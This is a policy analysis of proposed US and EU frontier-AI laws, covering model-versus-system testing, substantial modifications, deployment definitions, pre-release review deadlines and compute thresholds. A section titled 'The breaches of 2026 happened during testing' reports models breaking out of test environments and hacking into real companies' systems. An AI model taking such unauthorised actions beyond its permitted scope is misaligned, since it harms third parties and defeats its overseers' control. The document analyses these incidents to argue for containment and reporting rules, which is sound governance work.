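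Testing the whole system instead of the model alone can change the result of a review. In the SWE-agent experiment described earlier, the same model repaired nearly ten times as many software faults once it had a good interface, so testing a model without tools can understate the danger. Filters reduce what a user can get out of a model, so testing without them can overstate the danger of the product on sale.

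What to test depends on who might do harm. An ordinary customer gets the whole system, including its filters. Someone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, gets the model without the filters and can add tools to it. For an open release, reviewers should therefore test the bare model together with the best tools a user could reasonably add. For a hosted service, reviewers learn more about everyday misuse by testing the system, but they still need to test the bare model to judge how much harm a theft could cause.

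The FRONTIER Act, a text from the US House of Representatives, applies its compute threshold, reports and emergency orders to a "frontier model". But the changes that require a new report, such as an added feature, are mostly changes to the system. A developer would have to report on a model again because it changed the software around it, which is sensible but doesn't fit well with the Act's definitions.

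The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), defines an AI system more broadly, as "a particular model, program, or tool". The Secretary of Energy could ask a developer for the code, the training data, the weights and "the interface engine or other implementation". This would let evaluators examine the whole product, but the definition doesn't settle whether a developer that sells a chatbot, a programming tool and an agent, all built on the same weights, has one advanced system or three. Reviewing the model once, and each product only for what it adds, would avoid most of the duplication.

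Suppose a start-up connects a developer's hosted model to laboratory robots. Under the FRONTIER Act, the start-up has no duties because it has not trained a model, and the developer has not changed its model. Under S. 2938, anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system counts as a developer and must take part in the federal programme. The bill does not define "substantially modifies", so it is unclear whether connecting robots qualifies.

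### When a changed model counts as new

The FRONTIER Act requires a report on any frontier model that "is new or includes a substantial modification". It does not define "new". A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model and if that change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The second condition excludes trivial changes such as a redesigned menu. It also brings back a version of the circularity problem, since a developer has to form a view of the risk before it knows whether it must assess the risk.

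The bill would leave the details to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write criteria. Large developers would also have to describe in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial.

Under the European Commission's guideline, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is meant to separate companies that adapt a model from those that in effect make a new one. The guideline does not determine when a developer's changes to its own model call for a new review.

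The two rules give very different results for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for which a third is 10^26.

| Change | FRONTIER Act | One-third guideline, if another company makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^24 operations | Unclear: the weights change but the way of deploying them may not | Not new: 1 percent of the original compute |
| A new tool that lets the model act as an agent | Substantial, if it calls for a risk assessment | Not new: no training compute |
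| Release of the weights | Substantial, if it calls for a risk assessment; the bill lists it as an example | Not new: no training compute |
| Small weekly updates | Unclear: no rule for adding them up | Not new, unless the total counts and passes a third |

Each rule has a gap that could leave the fine-tune unreviewed. If the developer trains the model further on expert laboratory protocols, the model may gain the kind of ability that reviews are meant to find. But the bill's definition concerns how the developer deploys the model, which stays the same, so the developer would have to report only if the result counts as "new". Under the European guideline, few modifiers would reach the threshold of a third of the original compute, because fine-tuning usually takes far less, as noted earlier. Several companies could also modify a model one after another, each using 20 percent of the original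 compute. A rule applied to each company separately would never cover them, however much the last version differed from the first.

The American bill might cover too many companies that fine-tune a downloaded model. It counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so if the original model exceeded 10^26 operations, the modified one does too, however little compute the second company added. Under a literal reading, that company has arguably trained a frontier model and become a frontier developer. A university group that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a large open-weight model could then owe a public report. A court would probably read the bill more narrowly, but the bill could settle the question in advance by setting a minimum share of compute that the second developer must add, even one much lower than a third.

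The bill handles a release of weights better than the guideline does. A developer might sell access to a model for a year, with filters in place, and then let anyone download it. The training compute has not changed, but users can now remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. The bill's weakness is that it allows the developer to publish its report "concurrently with" the release, so outsiders could first learn of a problem when it is too late to withdraw the weights.

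Continual updates are a problem for any rule that compares each version with the one before. Suppose a law requires a new review when a model gains five points on a test of dangerous abilities, and weekly updates add half a point each. If each update is compared with the previous week's version, none requires a review, although the model gains 26 points in a year. Comparing each update with the last reviewed version would require a review every ten weeks, so a statute should specify that version as the point of comparison.

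The FRONTIER Act requires a very large developer's outside assessor to file an extra report if it concludes that new abilities or material changes have invalidated its earlier finding that the developer controls its risks adequately. The report is due within seven days of that conclusion. This leaves the judgement to someone who does not profit from the update, provided that the assessor notices the change.

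How broad the trigger should be depends on the requirement it sets off. "Adding a new feature" is a tolerable trigger for a published report. Under the American AI Security Act, however, each substantial modification could require up to 60 days of government review before deployment. If its regulations copied the FRONTIER Act's examples, a developer that added one significant feature a month could have a review pending at all times. Such a law would also need an exception for changes that only repair or strengthen safeguards, because delaying them would leave users with weaker safeguards.

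### What counts as deployment

The FRONTIER Act defines deploying a frontier model as making it available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers a paid service, a download and a private contract with one customer. By this definition, OpenAI would have deployed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it gave the model to a limited set of organisations to use.

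The bill does not count giving a model to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model" as deployment. Without this exclusion, a developer that sent an unreleased model to outside testers would already have deployed it, so it could not use them to meet a duty to test before deployment.

The word "primary" is difficult to apply. A developer might give 200 companies early access for two months, charge them the normal price and ask them to report faults. The developer could call this an evaluation, but the customers would be using the model to run their businesses. A court could decide which purpose is primary by looking at the price, the number of users and what they did with the answers. A legislature could make this inquiry unnecessary by limiting the exclusion to testers who do not pay for access and do not use the results commercially.

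The bill also allows confidential deployments. A developer that supplies a model under secrecy obligations for security reasons can postpone the public report until the first deployment without such obligations. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the confidential deployment begins.

Since deployment requires a third party, use by the developer's own staff is not deployment. The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's, but it does not specify whether affiliates are third parties. If they are not, a conglomerate could introduce a new model in dozens of subsidiaries with tens of thousands of employees before it had to submit a report.

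S. 2938 defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to an advanced system "outside the custody of the developer". The definition expressly includes open-source releases and has no exclusion for evaluators, so a developer would have to comply with the federal programme before giving its model to a private testing firm. A developer could also argue that offering a hosted model is not deployment, because the weights never leave its data centre and so remain in its custody. That argument would exempt most commercial models and ought to fail, but the words "to any person other than the developer" in the definition would have prevented it.

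### From voluntary access to a ban on release

The form of review now in force is the weakest. According to MeriTalk, Executive Order 14409 provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Developers can decline, and the order gives the government no power to stop a release if the tests go badly.

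Voluntary arrangements can constrain companies more in practice than on paper. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted improvising regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Companies that expect such interventions have a reason to cooperate, though they cannot know the terms in advance.

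The FRONTIER Act would add binding duties without requiring approval before release. Its parts work at different times:

1. Before training or operating a frontier model, a large developer must have filed a disclosure statement with its owners and contact persons and paid a fee. This is a registration, and nobody assesses the model.
2. By the day of release, every frontier developer publishes a report on the model, including any risk assessments made under its safety framework and their results.
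3. At least every six months, a very large developer's licensed assessor reports on whether its safety framework, internal controls and risk reduction are adequate.
4. The developer has 14 days to set out its response to the recommendations, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on that response.
5. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments at any time, for example after an accident.
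6. If the assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The requirement to publish a report does not by itself require a developer to test its model. Only large developers need a safety framework, so a smaller frontier developer may have no assessments to include. It could comply by publishing a page that lists the model's languages, intended uses and release date. The assessor mainly examines the company. If it delivers a report on 1 March and the developer releases a new model on 2 March, the next regular report may not come until September.

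Only an emergency order could stop a model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and anyone who broke one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

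An order would also apply more broadly than the rest of the bill. By default, it would cover every model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the one it names, and later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. This last group includes the distilled "student" models that the compute threshold misses. The bill thus contains a workable concept of a derived model but uses it only for emergencies.

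The Senate Democrats' bill to create an AI Safety Board would provide for 45 days of access, compared with the 30 days the executive order allows.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make deployment depend on a government review. As MeriTalk describes it, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could deploy the model generally only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

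S. 2938 has the harshest wording. It bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and supplying the materials it requests. The fine is at least $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets maximum penalties. S. 2938 sets no deadline for the evaluation.

The ban depends only on whether a developer participates in the programme. The programme gives each participant a formal report on the risks it found, but no clause requires the report to be favourable before deployment. A developer that handed over everything could apparently release its system even after an alarming report. The bill's effect therefore depends heavily on how the Secretary of Energy interprets "participate". If the Secretary treated participation as incomplete until testing had finished, developers would have to wait for the tests to end, with no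 limit on how long that could take.

| Instrument | Step before release | Time limit | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access for the government, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days | No power to block under the order |
| FRONTIER Act | Published report, at the latest on release | No waiting period | Release goes ahead unless the Secretary issues an emergency order |
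| American AI Security Act | NSA review | 30 days, plus 30 | Release generally depends on following the recommendations |
| S. 2938 | Participation in a federal programme | None set | No bar in the text |

S. 2938 also has timing problems. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to establish the programme, but the ban has no matching delay. Read literally, the bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system until the programme existed. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no expiry date.

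The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way any part of the federal government, including the President, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorises the restriction and expressly refers to the section on those orders. If Congress also passed the NSA review, the law creating the review would need that reference for the review to hold back a model on this ground.

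### Deadlines, staff and the power to delay

A pre-deployment review with a deadline constrains developers only to the extent that the reviewer has enough staff to meet it. Suppose an agency has three teams, and each needs 45 days to review a model. If developers submitted models at even intervals, the teams could review about 24 a year. If eight arrive in the same week, the teams finish three on day 45, three more on day 90 and the last two on day 135. If models can be released by default after 60 days, five of the eight could be released before their reviews are finished. With six teams, two models could still be released before their reviews are finished.

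Bunching of this kind is plausible. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Default release also gives developers a reason to submit incomplete files, because the deadline gets closer while the agency asks for missing documents. The statute can remove this incentive by starting the review period only when the file is complete.

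Qualified reviewers are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a proposed federal framework relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to build. Gottheimer says private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. If both claims are right, moving reviews from the government to private firms would not solve the shortage soon.

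The FRONTIER Act deals with the shortage of outside assessors by postponing the duty to use one. Very large developers need one only from one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with capacity to take on a client. This is fair to the companies, which could not comply before an assessor was available, but it also means the duty will not take effect if the department never licenses anyone.

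Emergency orders also depend on staff, because a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the department has five days left to issue a final order. If it misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary cannot issue another without materially different facts.

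The obvious remedy is to bar deployment until the reviewer has finished. In the example, all eight models would then get a full review, and the last two developers would wait four and a half months. But an official could block a model indefinitely without ever deciding against it. A developer can challenge a refusal and the reasons for it in court, but it has much less to challenge if the official never decides. An administration could use the delay to punish a company it disliked, and a long enough delay could ruin a small developer whatever the merits of its model. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related complaint that Anthropic's proposals make the regulator the single point of failure, with nobody checking the officials who can shut models down.

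Both dangers are real, but a legislature can limit them. The FRONTIER Act's final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them only with a new written finding. Similarly, an agency running a release gate could hold a model past the deadline if it gave a specific reason that a court could review. The default could also depend on the kind of release. Release by default is a tolerable risk for a hosted model, because the developer can switch it off if it turns out to be dangerous. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a default of waiting is easier to defend because they cannot be recalled.

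### The breaches of 2026 happened during testing

The reviews described so far are meant to find dangers before the public meets them. In 2026, however, several models caused harm outside their developers' walls while still under test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases:

- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which had detected an intrusion a week before.
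- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. It had found the cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.
- On 5 August, it emerged that Meta's Muse model had broken into another company during security testing by Irregular, an outside firm.
- On 18 September, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking abilities.

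A rule that applies only at release would have prevented none of these breaches, because testing led to them. In Meta's case an outside evaluator had the model, and the FRONTIER Act does not count giving a model to an outside evaluator as deployment. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will also create more opportunities for such accidents, unless it sets rules for how testers contain the models.

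The FRONTIER Act would at least require a developer to report a critical safety incident, including one during internal use, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Google's disclosure came about four months after the event and followed questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. But the breaches do not fit the bill's list of incidents well. The nearest item is "loss of control" of a model, which the bill does not define. If testers tell a model to attack a practice target and a faulty set-up lets it reach a real company, the developer could say that the model did as instructed and nobody lost control of it. Adding unauthorised access to other people's systems to the list would close this gap.

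These cases are better evidence for containment rules than for a general review of internal use. The Google and Meta cases came from hacking or security tests, where testers deliberately have a model attack something, so they provide less evidence about what happens when employees use a new model to write code or analyse data.

### Reviewing internal use and training

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards earlier review during 2026. In June he wanted frontier models to go through testing and audits like cars, aircraft or drugs, and wrote that "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That proposal focused on release, but his outline of 30 November also covers training and use inside the company.

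Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. Several would take effect well before release:

- A developer would assess safety, alignment and security risks before it trained a frontier model or used one internally, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. (Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions.)
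- Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models, and the authorities could block a release or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work within the company with access like that of employees.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the developer could use it to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the period.
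- The government could block training as well as deployment when models pass set levels of ability without matching progress in safety, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.

A review before training differs from an evaluation because there is no model to test yet. The reviewer can examine how well the developer protects its weights, how it will contain tests, what the previous model could do and what smaller trial runs suggest about the next. Anthropic's reasons for delaying a training run show what such a review might cover. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor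 avansate* reports that Anthropic has also postponed the internal deployment of a frontier model.

Suppose a developer finishes a new leading model every 120 days and uses each one to help build the next. Anthropic's present voluntary rule requires a 14-day wait before that use, with an exemption for safety research, which leaves 106 days. A legal wait of 60 days would leave 60 days of use, and a 90-day wait would leave 30. If the developer needed a year per model, a 90-day wait would still leave 275 days. The rule restricts developers most when development is fastest, as intended. It also needs a definition of "significantly more capable" that counts small improvements cumulatively, for the same reason as the rules on weekly updates.

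The strongest reason to review unreleased models inside companies is that AI now speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A flaw in an unreleased model could therefore affect its successors before any release review. A law that covers only release also gives developers a reason to keep their most capable models in-house for longer, where they receive the least outside scrutiny.

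Recommendations that California's governor released in November also call for early review. They would require independent safety testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement.

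Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs justified the plan partly by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy said the aim was for companies to show that they had done their homework before their systems "go into wide use". A duty timed to wide use would come too late to address the danger Jacobs named. The emergency power could address it if the final text lets the government use that power on models not yet on sale.

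Opponents of stricter rules mainly warn of delay. According to InfoCom, President Trump has argued that China could catch up and that strict regulation could slow American progress. Amodei himself writes that halting development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He would tighten export controls to preserve the American lead and allow time for caution. He considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help with research would use up a noticeable part of the lead, but the delay would apply only to that use.

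Le Pogam and other critics add that rules written around the largest laboratories will favor companies with many lawyers and keep newcomers out of the market. The high compute thresholds discussed earlier partly address this complaint, since they exempt most newcomers from the rules.

Other critics find the plan too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case review must fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams (2026) quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI calls the waiting periods too short. Westover and Sheffield's criticism has some merit, since a negative test result proves little. But it also applies to every review at release, and it leads naturally to a ban of the kind that Representative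 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose.

Anthropic's record is a good reason to doubt how hard it will lobby for its outline, though it has no bearing on whether internal review is a good idea. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the outline but notes that the only federal bill the company had backed, a draft from October, did none of these things. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

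The practical objection to reviewing every internal version before it is used is that a developer may produce dozens of variants for each model it releases, which would multiply the work of review without a matching gain in safety. Review at regular intervals avoids this. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the government a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless both sides agreed on another schedule. The outside assessors of very large developers would also have to cover internal use.

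The bill leaves out the smaller frontier developers. The heavily funded start-up in the previous chapter's example could run its model internally for years without assessing the risk or publishing a report on it. It would have to report a critical incident, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but the government might have no earlier sign that anything was wrong.

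## Changing the definition as AI advances

A compute threshold set by a legislature stays fixed as AI advances. Developers train ever larger models, so a threshold that once covered a few leading systems comes to cover dozens. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given capability with less compute, and a model as dangerous as those that first concerned the legislature can later fall below the threshold. Over-inclusion and under-inclusion both grow over time, and moving the threshold to correct one makes the other worse.

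### More models cross the threshold

In April 2025 Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. The forecast works in four steps:

1. It projects all the compute used for AI, which grows 4.1-fold a year in the median case. This rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
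2. It assigns 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models.
3. It assumes that the largest model of each year usually takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute.
4. It divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent, and then fills each size class with models until the compute runs out.

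Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

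These totals are cumulative and include models that nobody uses any more, so the yearly increase matters more to a reviewing agency. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028, compared with 17 in 2026. In the previous chapter's example, each review team could handle about eight models a year, so the agency would need three teams in 2026 and five in 2028.

The latest firm counts are from April 2025, when the forecast was made. About 30 public models then exceeded 10^25 operations, and two exceeded 10^26. The first figure was already close to the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of that year, with eight months to go. For 10^26, however, the 2026 Mondaq article on the Illinois law still put the number at a handful, while the forecast interval for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Growth may have been slower than expected, or developers of closed models may just have stopped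 disclosing their compute. The known count is a minimum, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90 percent intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because those years were part of the 2017 to 2023 data they had used to fit the method. Their database covers only notable models, which biases the medians downward, and they do not count versions modified by other companies. But they do count models sold only in China, which neither American nor European rules would cover.

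### The same capability for less compute

If training methods become g times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t operations after t years.

| Yearly gain (g) | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

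Estimates of g cover roughly this range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains between 1.8 and 5.3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a common scale built from many benchmarks and estimated a higher rate, around 6. Ball's estimate that a capability becomes ten times cheaper in a year is higher still, but it includes falling hardware costs. All of these are averages over general abilities, and the rate for one dangerous skill could be quite different.

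Suppose a legislature is satisfied with what a threshold of 10^26 covers at the end of 2026, which is 24 models on the median forecast. To keep the number of models about the same until the end of 2028, it would have to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10^27, which 27 models would then exceed. To keep covering the same capability with g at 3, it would have to lower the threshold ninefold, to 1.1 × 10^25. The two new thresholds differ by a factor of 90. An official instructed to "keep the threshold up to date" would not know whether to raise or lower it.

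Lowering the threshold to account for more efficient training would also bring in older models. Some 165 models would have exceeded 10^25 by then, and many of the older ones, built with less efficient methods, would be far less capable than the models the legislature meant to cover. A lower threshold should therefore apply only to models whose training began after the change. Even so, it would cover many more new models, so it suits an inexpensive duty, such as a short screening test, better than a ban on release.

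There is also an argument for no longer requiring evaluation for some capabilities. If software companies have repaired the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit, a 2028 model with the same skill does less harm. But a fixed threshold exempts such models from evaluation whether or not companies have repaired the flaws.

### A threshold that follows the largest training run

A legislature could instead define the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. In one version that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes, the regulator looks up the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. The definition then covers any model trained in that period with at least a tenth as much compute.

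Tying the threshold to the compute of the largest training run keeps the regulator's workload fairly steady. The median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 percent intervals run from 6 to 35. A threshold of about a third of the largest run's compute would cover 6 to 8 models a year, and one of about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. How steady the number stays depends on the largest run continuing to grow. In 2024, when the largest recorded run was smaller than the previous year's, the median estimate was 31 models.

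The weakness of a relative threshold is that a model does not become safer when a larger one appears. For example, if the largest run today uses 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, it will reach about 10^28 in two years, and the threshold will be 10^27. A new model identical to today's leader would no longer be covered. A new model trained with 8 × 10^26 operations would also be exempt, even if methods nine times as efficient made it match one that takes 7.2 × 10^27 operations today, 14 times the present record. A relative threshold therefore becomes under-inclusive faster than a fixed one, because it rises as runs grow while better methods make the models below it more capable.

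Like a relative capability definition, a threshold based on the largest training run is hard for developers to plan around. Fixing the threshold for three months at a time helps only developers whose training runs take less than three months. If the company with the largest run never discloses it, the regulator will set the threshold too low and cover more models than the legislature intended.

Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative compute threshold depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's distance from the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense for rationing scarce reviewers, but a legislature worried about a particular danger also needs a fixed threshold, or one that falls as methods improve.

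### Who may move the threshold

Most of the legal texts have a clause for updating the definition, and the clauses give the final decision to different people.

| Text | Who decides | What can change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, by regulation | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | Review at least every two years |
| S. 2938 | Congress, on a proposal from the Secretary of Energy | The whole definition | No schedule |
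| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Secretary of the new department | Compute threshold | Every year |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, in either direction | When necessary |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after recommendations from the Department of Technology | Definitions of frontier model and developer | Recommendations every year |
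| 2024 Senate bill (lapsed) | Congress, after recommendations from the Secretary of Commerce | Definition of a covered model | Recommendations at least every two years |

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, contradicts itself on how its thresholds can change. It lets the Under Secretary "by regulation increase" them. The next paragraph requires the same official to set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Such advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations presented a catastrophic risk, meeting this requirement would mean lowering the threshold, which the official has no power to do.

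An upward-only rule makes more sense for the dollar amounts. Inflation of 3 percent a year would reduce the real value of a $5 billion revenue test by about a quarter in ten years, and raising the figure would restore it. For compute, the rule makes mistaken increases permanent. An Under Secretary who raised the threshold to 10^27 and later regretted it could argue that repealing the regulation is not a decrease, but a developer exempted by the increase would contest that.

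The bill also requires the official to determine every two years whether an increase is warranted and to publish the reasons. It doesn't require the official to consider a decrease, so Congress might never learn that the threshold had become too high. Replacing "increase" with "adjust" in both places would solve this. The drafters should also correct the cross-references, which point to lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered.

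Under S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only once a joint resolution approving it has become law. A joint resolution needs both chambers and either the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The bill provides no fast procedure for the vote, so a filibuster could block it. Congress could change the definition in the same way without this clause. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill leaves lawmakers to decide when and how to recalibrate the threshold, and some high-risk systems may fall below it in the meantime. If methods became three times as efficient every year over the programme's planned seven years, a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start would take less than 5 × 10^22 at the end.

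Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that accounts for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency", and update it yearly. But the plan would have no legal force until Congress acted on it.

The Standard reports that under the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the secretary of the new department would annually adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment even after the initial pause. The secretary's threshold would therefore determine which developers need a licence to sell their models.

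The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the most flexible power of any instrument in force. The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, through secondary legislation known as delegated acts. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission is to use the power where the thresholds must change to "reflect the state of the art", which favours higher thresholds as training runs grow. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, allows changes in only one direction and ties them to an aim that does not depend on the state of the art.

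SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to make its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027, though the legislature does not have to act on them. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training if the definition will cover them, and it must follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purpose.

The 2024 bill, which the US Congress never passed, also relied on advice, but the Secretary of Commerce would have based any recommended change on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Compute could then have served as the working threshold, with capability tests used to decide when to change it. The clause is headed "Alternate definition" but does not contain one, and it would not have required Congress to vote.

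### Officials or legislators

The usual argument for letting officials change the definition is that they can act quickly. It is a good argument, but officials are slower than it suggests. The FRONTIER Act requires the normal American procedure for regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final text. If that took a year, the bill's minimum wait of 180 days before a new threshold applies would bring the total to about eighteen months. Over that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if it fell threefold a year (g = 3), and about fifteenfold if it fell sixfold a year (g = 6). An agency with power to lower a threshold would therefore have to set it for the technology expected when the threshold takes effect, not for the technology at the time of the draft.

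Congress is likely to take longer. Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats cannot end a filibuster alone, and Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. If every correction to the definition needed a new statute, each one would compete for time with those committees' other work.

A statute can also give officials more expertise. The 2024 bill would have required the new office to employ specialists in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and its head would have needed national security experience and Senate confirmation. But the office could only have recommended changes to the definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who sets the thresholds, and the bill's definition of the post requires no particular expertise. The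 *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a board of AI experts that would give independent scientific and technical advice. Congress is also building some knowledge of its own through a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined, and they plan to help write AI bills.

Industry can influence either an agency or Congress. An agency's rulemaking leaves a public record of who asked for what and how the agency answered, while a conversation with a senator usually leaves none. It matters more whether the official who sets the threshold can lower it as well as raise it. If the official can only raise it, companies gain from every successful request and risk nothing by asking, while opponents can at best preserve the present figure. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider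 how a change would affect the companies subject to its costlier duties.

A presidential administration that disliked the law could raise the threshold to 10^28 operations. The median forecast is that no model will exceed that level before 2028 and only three will by the end of that year. A court could strike down such a regulation if the evidence did not support it, but the lawsuit would take time. If the regulation survived, a later administration could not simply reverse it. A power to both raise and lower the threshold would allow the reversal, but it would also let an administration hostile to AI companies lower the threshold just as sharply.

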